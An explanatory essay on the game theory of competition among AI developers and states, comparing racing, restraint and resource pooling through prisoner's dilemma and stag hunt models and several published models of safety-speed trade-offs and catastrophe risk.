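# Competition or pooled resources in advanced AI: which outcome is stable for nations and firms

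## What pooling resources means and when an outcome is stable

A few firms, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments in both countries regard this work as a source of economic and military power, so states compete as well as firms. Each firm or state can develop AI as fast as possible to be first or stay ahead, which writers on the subject call racing. It can also hold back, or combine its resources with a rival's. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to compare these options. The question is whether the incentives around advanced AI lead rivals to combine resources or to race.

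### Restraint and pooling

In this literature, "cooperation" can mean restraint or pooling. Restraint means developing AI more slowly or more safely than a party otherwise would, without building anything jointly, as under a treaty to pause. Pooling means combining compute (the chips and data centres on which models run), money, staff, data or results so that several parties build or use the same AI. For example, two states might pay for a shared laboratory, which might well develop AI at full speed.

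Most formal work deals with restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, each of two states chooses either to race towards superintelligence or to pause, with no option to build it together. Even if pausing is stable in such a model, that doesn't show whether the same two states would share a data centre.

Developers can pool resources to different degrees. In a limited form, they exchange safety findings about how their models fail and which remedies work, but still compete with separate models. Sharing compute goes further because the parties then depend on the same machines. Anthropic has committed to buy computing capacity from Google and SpaceXAI, both of which make competing models, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Such purchases spread the cost of a data centre over more than one developer, but they are not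 full pooling because each developer still trains and keeps its own model.

A joint venture is a separate body that its parents own together, with its own budget and a contract over who may use what it makes. The parents can keep running rival programmes alongside it, whereas a merger or a single international project ends the separate programmes. Open release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. It needs no partner's consent but gives away more than any of the other forms. Their results are excludable, meaning that members can withhold them from those who did not contribute, and open release gives up that power.

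### Two games

An outcome is an equilibrium if no party gains by changing only its own choice. This is a narrow kind of stability, and an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use it to present the view they argue against, that a state should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

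| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in either case, and the same holds for B, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Each gets 2, though both would get 3 if they both held back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar result for the United States and China: mutual cooperation yields the most growth, but in a single round the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

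In such a game, a party is tempted by what it can take from a rival that holds back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Building them reduces a side's payoff by 1, and whoever builds first can take 2 from the other side. A lone builder therefore gains 1 and the other side loses 2. If both build, neither takes anything and each loses 1.

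The stag hunt, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms took from a story in Rousseau, has a different structure. Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001) describes two hunters who each choose between a hare, which either can catch alone, and a stag, which they can catch only together. A hare is worth 3, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who hunts stag, so the obstacle to cooperation is doubt about whether the partner will do so.

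The following version, with racing in the place of hare hunting, allows the arithmetic to be done by hand.

| | B cooperates | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. A's average payoff is 4*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Cooperating is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. A party that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to cooperate should therefore still race.

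If danger cuts the payoff from racing to 1, whatever the other side does, cooperating is better when 4*p* > 1, so the threshold falls to 1/4. The drop is this large partly because the lone cooperator's payoff stays at 0. But if a reckless rival caused a catastrophe, the cautious party would suffer too. If that risk lowers the payoff from cooperating alone to −1, the condition becomes 5*p* − 1 > 1 and the threshold is 2/5. Shared danger still favours cooperation, but less than it would if caution kept a party safe.

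Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own argument has this difficulty. In one revised table they lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1 and the payoff from racing alone to 3, level with mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. That is strictly correct, but racing still does as well as holding back against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so any doubt about the rival's restraint favours racing. The game would be a true stag hunt only if the payoff from racing alone were below 3. They stress that the order of the payoffs matters more than the numbers, and they rest part of their case on the claim that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, an effect that no fixed table includes.

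The same table of numbers describes pooling less well than restraint. A state that pauses alone loses ground at once, but a firm whose offer of a joint venture is refused loses very little, because it can go back to racing. Suppose each party gets 4 if both sign and 2 otherwise, and *p* is the probability that the other signs. Signing then gives an expected 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than the 2 from refusing whenever *p* is above zero. The difficulty is instead in meeting the joining condition, which is that each party must expect at least as much from the pool as from its outside option, what it would get if it refused to join. Trust becomes a problem again after signing, once a party has handed over methods or staff that it cannot take back.

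### Reaching a stable outcome

Two equilibria can both be stable while rivals reach only one of them. An attractor is an equilibrium that the parties reach from a range of starting points as they adjust to each other, and that range is its basin of attraction. In the example, suppose that each side initially believes there is a 60% chance that the other will cooperate. The expected payoff is 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from racing, so both race, each sees the other race, and their expectations of cooperation fall further. If they start at 70%, the expected payoffs are 2.8 and 2.7, so both cooperate, and what they observe confirms the choice. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases, but the parties move away from it when they start at 60%. The basin of mutual cooperation covers a third of the possible beliefs. With racing worth 1, it covers three quarters, including both of these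 starting points.

The same pattern appears in a much richer model of restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for developers that either always take the safe course or never do. When an unsafe developer's risk of losing its winnings is below about 0.52, unsafe development is the only equilibrium, and above about 0.92 safe development is. Between those values both are stable, and the outcome depends on whether the initial share of safe developers is above or below the level at which the two courses have equal payoffs. With the paper's payoffs, that level is about 85% when the risk is 0.55, 40% when it is 0.7 and 3% when it is 0.9. Over most of this range, then, the starting mix matters, but the parties need less trust in each other as the risk rises.

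Skyrms is pessimistic about moving from the bad equilibrium to the good one. He uses replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Near the point where everyone hunts hare, hare hunting earns more, so the population slides back. Small random mistakes occasionally let it escape, but they can also tip it out of stag hunting, and over the long run it spends almost all its time hunting hare. This happens because hare hunting is "risk dominant", meaning it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to do either. Racing is risk dominant in the example above, where the threshold is 2/3. Cooperation becomes risk dominant once danger brings the threshold below one half.

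Cooperation is harder in larger groups. If a stag hunt needs every member and each decides independently, joining is worthwhile under Skyrms's payoffs only if a single partner is at least 75% likely to turn up, or if each of five partners is at least about 94% likely to. Skyrms finds that cooperation can spread when hunters learn whom to hunt with faster than they change strategy, because stag hunters then find one another, prosper, and attract imitators. Firms have some freedom to choose their partners, but the United States and China have almost none if each regards the other as its main rival.

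### Forces for and against pooling

Which game the parties are in depends on what they are choosing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Public statements are poor evidence of which game a party is in. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's share prospectus as showing that it will not slow the frontier alone and thinks most of the effort useless unless the whole industry joins. A player in either game would take that position, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also gain when others slow down.

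The shared danger in the example favours restraint directly, but it favours pooling only if a joint project would be safer than separate ones. Knowledge favours pooling more specifically, because a training method or a finished model can serve a second user without becoming less useful to the first. From this property and owners' ability to exclude users, Babic and Wong (2026) infer in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that competition in AI resembles a stag hunt. This inference is too quick. There is something to gain from sharing a model that two parties can both use, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma if sole possession is worth more to the owner than shared possession.

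A prize for being first has that effect. If the payoff from racing alone in the example rises from 3 to 5, no degree of trust makes cooperation the better choice. The results of racing models depend largely on the size of this prize.

Concern for relative position can have the same effect without any prize. Suppose each side subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own because a rival's gain worries it. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1 and cooperating alone −1.5, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once each side subtracts more than a quarter of its rival's payoff, a modest amount of rivalry for two great powers.

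Hidden work is another obstacle. A member that can secretly train its own model may take the pool's results and still try to be first. Partners who suspect this will lower their estimate of *p*.

### What frontier development costs

The remaining reason to pool resources is the rising fixed cost of the most advanced models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year and training compute 5-fold. Figures for single training runs are less certain. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to track the cost of the most expensive run to date, and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. At 3.5-fold a year, it would have risen about sixtyfold by July 2026, so the two measures do not agree.

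The final training run is a small part of the total cost. Anthropic spent an estimated $5.9 billion or more on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion on compute for all purposes in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that the company has also signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing.

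Data centres account for the largest sums. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so almost all of the money is spent before the site starts running. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, and they spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This total covers more than frontier development, since most AI compute probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

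Developers have a reason to share costs of this kind because two that do similar research each pay for it in full, while copying the result costs almost nothing. If two firms with Anthropic's research bill ran one programme instead of two identical ones, each would save about $3 billion in half a year. Real programmes overlap less, so the saving would be smaller. The design of the joint venture would determine how the partners divide it.

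A firm facing high costs can raise money from investors instead of pooling resources with rivals. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. The strain is easier to see at Amazon. Its free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Amazon still plans to spend about $220 billion this year. For now, the pressure to share costs is probably greatest for developers that are behind and for states too small to raise such sums alone, which are also the partners a leader needs least.

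## Why a contest to be first can make racing stable

A two-by-two table fixes the size of the prize for being first and allows only two levels of caution. Economists and philosophers have built fuller models in which several developers each decide how much safety to give up for speed. These models are mainly about restraint, but they include pooling when two developers merge or the winner shares its gains.

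### Buying speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that much later work starts from. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

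A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The prize for winning is therefore *e*, the difference in value between the team's own success and a rival's. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model, interprets µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

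Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se*, because the AI succeeds with probability *s* and the team values its own success *e* more than the rival's. The expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/*n*, from the added risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

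Enmity and the number of teams enter this formula only as a product, so halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own carelessness does harm only if it wins, and each team expects to win less often in a larger field, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same.

### Rivals who know where they stand

A team that knows its own capability *x*, but not its rivals', chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the greatest risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. This level is just low enough that the runner-up would not benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake.

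The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following probabilities of disaster when µ = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. Such teams all take the same moderate precautions, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to take more risk.

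The other two cases rank less consistently. With two teams and µ and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private, meaning each team knows only its own. Extra teams can lower the risk when capabilities are private. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

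*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners when they discover they are close. The paper also finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. The warning against sharing information is therefore the least secure of the 2013 results. The result about enmity is the most secure, since lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know.

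Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams pool their work by sharing technologies or merging into joint projects. But in their formulas, a merger only removes a team. A real merger would also combine the teams' strengths, so its effect would depend on who merged. If the two strongest teams merged, they would lead the third team by more than the strongest had led the second, and the winner could take more precautions. If two weaker teams merged and nearly caught up with the leader, the leader would have to take fewer.

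### Dividing a fixed budget

In the 2013 model, precautions lower a team's score but use up no resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead assume that resources are limited in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of the pool on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

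They also identify a critical number of firms. When there are fewer firms than this, each expects to gain from the arrival of AGI, but when there are more, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them.

A simple calculation, separate from the paper's own equations, shows how these results can arise. Suppose *n* firms have equal budgets and each spends a fraction *a* of its budget on speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and if it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability *a*. The winner gets *V* if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses *D* if there is one.

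When all firms choose the same *a*, a firm that raises its share slightly increases its chance of winning at the rate (*n* − 1)/(*n*²*a*). Winning is worth (1 − *a*)*V* more than losing. The increase also makes the firm's own AI more dangerous, which puts *V* + *D* at risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the firm wins. Gain and cost balance when

(*n* − 1)(1 − *a*)*V* / (*na*) = *V* + *D*.

With *V* and *D* both equal to 1, the results are as follows. The share spent on speed is also the probability of catastrophe.

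| Firms | Share spent on speed | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

The expected payoff reaches zero at *n* = 2 + *V*/*D*, which is three firms here and would be twelve if each firm's loss from a catastrophe were only a tenth of the prize's value.

Four firms keep racing despite an expected payoff of −0.09 each because leaving is worse. If one left, the other three would each spend 25% on speed, and the firm that left would still face the risk of a catastrophe but have no chance of the prize, for an expected payoff of −0.25. Dziuda gives the same explanation in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that since a catastrophe would also affect firms outside the market, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In the same article, Bueno de Mesquita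 adds that a firm in this position may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common constraints relieve the pressure on it.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it lowers the risk of doom below the critical number and raises it above. One possible explanation is impatience, and the simple calculation gives the same pattern once firms discount later payoffs. Firms that expect to gain from AGI spend partly to have it sooner. With larger budgets it will come soon anyway, so they can shift some spending to safety. Firms that expect to lose from AGI have a reason to delay it, but that reason weakens when large budgets bring it quickly whatever any one firm does.

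### Mergers and the number of rivals

A merger that leaves total resources unchanged reverses the effect of fragmentation. If the four firms in the example became two, each with twice the budget, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 27% to 20%, and the owners could expect a gain instead of a loss. A merger is the strongest form of pooling, but the benefit here comes from having fewer rivals and doesn't depend on any savings from shared work.

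Weaker forms of pooling may therefore have no such benefit. Two developers that share a data centre but train separate models still compete with each other. If sharing gives each more compute, the result about resources per firm applies, and the risk rises if the number of firms is above the critical number. Similarly, new money from a merger helps only if few enough firms remain. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that are left. The type of competitor also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve outcomes in some conditions, although it adds a competitor.

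The fixed pool is a strong assumption, since a new laboratory usually brings new investors and new chips. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead lets each lab keep its own compute as others enter. Each chooses what share of it to spend on research that makes models more capable. Gan calculates a racing hurdle, which is how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it:

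*nr* + κ(*n* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly early arrival decides who wins, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The formula has this form because each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the others and can take the prize from each rival. If the labs followed a common rule, the hurdle would be only *r*.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on research | Probability of catastrophe |
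|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

A common rule for three labs would reduce the probability to 6%. These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets κ so that three labs spend half their compute on research. The contest accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points in the three-lab hurdle, but mostly because Gan chose half as the target.

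Gan's comparison between three labs and two also understates what a merged lab could do, because it removes the third lab's compute instead of giving it to the merged lab. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Gan assumes that each lab adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, each lab may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

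Rivalry also makes safety requirements less effective. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would still fall, but only to 54%.

### A disaster that winner and loser share

A firm in these models can still choose how careful to be. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a later moment, when two states could each deploy AGI and the remaining question is who moves first. The paper, which Tan first posted in December 2025, gives the two sides these payoffs, with *q* for the probability that the AGI is safe:

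Leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

*V* is the value of safe AGI, *S* is the follower's share of it, *D* is each side's loss in a catastrophe, and *I* is the cost of deploying. Tan assumes that *S* is close to zero, so the first state takes almost everything. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is therefore better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*q*), however large *D* is.

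For example, let *I* = 1, *q* = 0.5, *D* = 10 and *S* = 0. A state prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 2, but its expected payoff from leading is positive only if AGI is worth more than 12. At a value of 6, the leader expects −3 and the follower −5, so each tries to lead. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If *D* doubles to 20, the region extends from 2 to 22. A worse catastrophe therefore does not discourage deployment, but it widens the range of values at which states deploy at an expected loss.

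The result depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of safety. Safety improves with time in the model, but both payoffs are for the same date, so this improvement is never a reason to wait. The model also has no outcome in which both states hold back. Tan defends this by treating the rival's acceleration as given once a race is under way, but acknowledges that in a model of the earlier decision whether to race, restraint is stable when the danger is large enough.

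The catastrophe matters again as soon as waiting might prevent it. Let *w* be the probability that the rival deploys now if the state waits, and suppose that neither side gains or loses anything if nobody deploys. With *S* = 0, moving first is then better only when

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*)*D*] / *q*.

If the rival is certain to deploy, the threshold is 2, as before. It rises to 3 if *w* is 0.9 and to 7 if *w* is 0.5. It also rises if the rival is certain to deploy but would do so later and more safely. If waiting raises the chance of a safe outcome from 0.5 to 0.7, the threshold is 6. The cancellation is exact only if waiting has no effect on the total risk, so a state that sees even a modest chance that its rival will hold back has some reason to wait.

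Distrust of a rival's competence has the opposite effect. If a state believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4, the threshold falls to zero, and the state would deploy even an AGI of no economic value to keep the rival from going first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and says it grows with *D*. The developers who most fear a catastrophe could therefore be the most eager to lead, if they also think they are the most careful.

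Tan proposes two remedies. One is a financial liability that only the leader pays, which breaks the symmetry between the two payoffs. To make the leader wait until deployment benefits the two states together, the liability would have to be 2*D*, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral against global ruin. The other is to guarantee the follower part of the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears once the follower's share reaches 45%. At exactly half, each state would prefer the other to deploy and pay the cost, so the problem would become free riding. Sharing the prize pools the results of AI but leaves the two programmes separate.

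### What rivals can see and agree

All four models leave out some of what would make cooperation easier.

| Model | Prize | Observation | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Winner's success is worth *e* more than a rival's | Capabilities may be hidden, private or public; nobody can react over time | None |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Very large for the first firm to reach AGI | Firms divide their resources once | None in the basic race; mergers and commitments come in as policies |
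| Gan | One lab wins the prize, but every surviving lab keeps a stake | Each lab sets one constant research share | None among racing labs; the common rule is a benchmark |
| Tan | Nearly everything goes to the first state | Both states know that either can deploy | None; someone else must enforce the sharing of the prize |

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that developers in the 2013 model choose only once, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. In the paper's own model, two rational firms do not race forever if each sees immediately when the other stops, although competition may carry them further than a monopolist would go.

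A commitment by one developer might work in place of an agreement. According to UChicago News, rivals in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that this depends on the prize and the number of labs. With three labs, if one slows down slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize is more than three times the stake that each lab keeps in any case. With four labs, the prize must be more than eight times that stake, and the others speed up if it is smaller.

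In the basic races, developers cannot sign a binding contract, although they would gain a good deal from one. In the budget example, each of four racing firms expects a payoff of −0.09. If they could bind themselves to spend almost nothing on speed, the risk would nearly vanish and each would expect about 0.25, a quarter of the prize. Each firm would therefore give up as much as 0.34 for a contract it could trust the others to keep.

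## When the shared danger makes restraint the better choice

Firms in a race value a binding contract because each gains by speeding up while its rivals hold back. If speeding up is dangerous enough, that gain disappears, and rivals may hold back without a contract. Researchers have calculated how large the danger must be for this to happen between two rival states, usually the United States and China. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what a state gains by holding back while its rival races. The calculations concern restraint, since neither state can offer to build AI jointly.

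### Danger against better odds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, let each of two countries choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Baseline is not a pause. It means developing AGI without neglecting risk for the sake of speed. Exactly one country gets there first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. At equal paces each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country's expected payoffs are then:

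| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerated** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

Accelerating improves a country's odds, and the improvement is worth *G* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). A country that accelerates while its rival stays at baseline gains *G* but loses *c*. If *G* is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a stag hunt (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game), and mutual restraint is stable.

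For example, let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, so that *G* = 2.

| | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerating alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerating | 5 | 3 |
| Baseline alone | 3 | 1 |

When *c* is 3, mutual restraint is stable even though the danger is much smaller than the first mover's advantage of 8. Abraham and colleagues write that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma when the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, but their own condition for stable restraint requires less danger than that. Since *G* can never exceed half of *A* − *B*, a danger greater than half of that difference is always enough to make restraint stable.

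Mutual restraint is not assured even when it is stable. If *p* is the probability that the rival stays at baseline, holding back is better only when *p* > *G*/*c*. In the example, a country needs to be 67% confident when *c* is 3 and 10% confident when *c* is 20. The required confidence never reaches zero, because if the rival accelerates, both countries already face the whole of *c*. Accelerating in response adds no danger and still gains *G*, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large *c* is.

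### Repeated choices and sabotage

Countries can revise their pace, but AGI arrives only once. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the two countries choose their pace again in each round, with a fixed probability *h* that AGI arrives in that round. Until it does, both earn returns from ordinary AI.

If each country keeps the same pace throughout, restraint is easier to sustain when it yields more in the rounds before AGI than accelerating alone would. With *G* = 2, *c* = 1 and *h* = 10%, the countries can expect nine rounds before the round that brings AGI, so an extra return of about 0.11 a round is enough to make restraint stable. But a faster developer may well have better products to sell, and in that case a long wait makes restraint harder.

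Repetition helps more when countries can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", in which both countries accelerate permanently once either does. If interim returns are the same at every pace, restraint is stable when *c* > *hG*. A defector has better odds for only one round before its rival responds, but still brings on the full danger. In the example, *c* would need to exceed only 0.2 instead of 2. This reduction depends on the rival noticing within one round, and on the assumption that acceleration affects who builds AGI but not when it arrives. If racing brought AGI sooner, there would be less time to punish a defector.

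Root, also writing for RAND, starts with the one-round game in which both states sabotage each other, then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation appear only when Root also includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

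Standard game theory allows for either cooperation or competition. If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A weapon or strike that could end the contest would have a similar effect, because a state that used it successfully would have no later punishment to fear.

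States can also slow a rival by sabotage, without any agreement. Some strategists hope this can support a deterrent called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that bids for dominance expects its rivals to disable its project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat is not credible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might gain time, but they expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make large, vulnerable data centres unnecessary. They also warn that if projects become hard to penetrate covertly, missiles may be the only threat left. Restraint of this kind would be temporary and could end in war.

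### Four regions of danger

The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, allows something that Abraham and colleagues rule out, which is a danger so great that a state holds back even against a rival that races. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- The capability gap Δ is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*.
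- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states and can exceed the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty σ determines how far the stronger state can count on winning.

A state's safety level is the probability that its superintelligence stays under control if it wins. The level is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the preprint bases on surveys of AI researchers. But racing also adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

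Take two equal states with *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 5. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, but a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or 0.08. The state that pauses alone expects 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15 × 5, or −0.43. The full set of payoffs is:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
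| **Race** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

This is a stag hunt in which pausing takes little trust, because it is the better choice if the rival is at least 20% likely to pause. If *C* were 2, that threshold would be 79%.

Each state has two thresholds. Above the lower one, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. With *R* for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, they are:

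Lower: *C* = (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))*R* − 1

Higher: *C* = (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)*R* − 1

For the two equal states, *R* is 0.5 and the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. When one state leads, its thresholds fall and the other state's rise. Comparing all four thresholds gives the regions below, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Lead Δ | Leader's chance at equal pace | Both race | Trust game: both race or both pause | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
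|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

The preprint calls the region where both sides race "preemption", the one where both pause "safe harmony", and the one where only the leader pauses "subversion". A strong leader will probably win anyway, so racing would add little to its chances while making its likely victory dangerous. The laggard has more to gain from racing and is less likely to cause harm by it. At a lead of 0.2, racing against a pausing leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and its carelessness does harm only if it wins.

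Pausing becomes easier when less depends on winning. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then does less to help a state win. The preprint describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one of the two states always succeeds, so σ measures only how much luck affects the contest.

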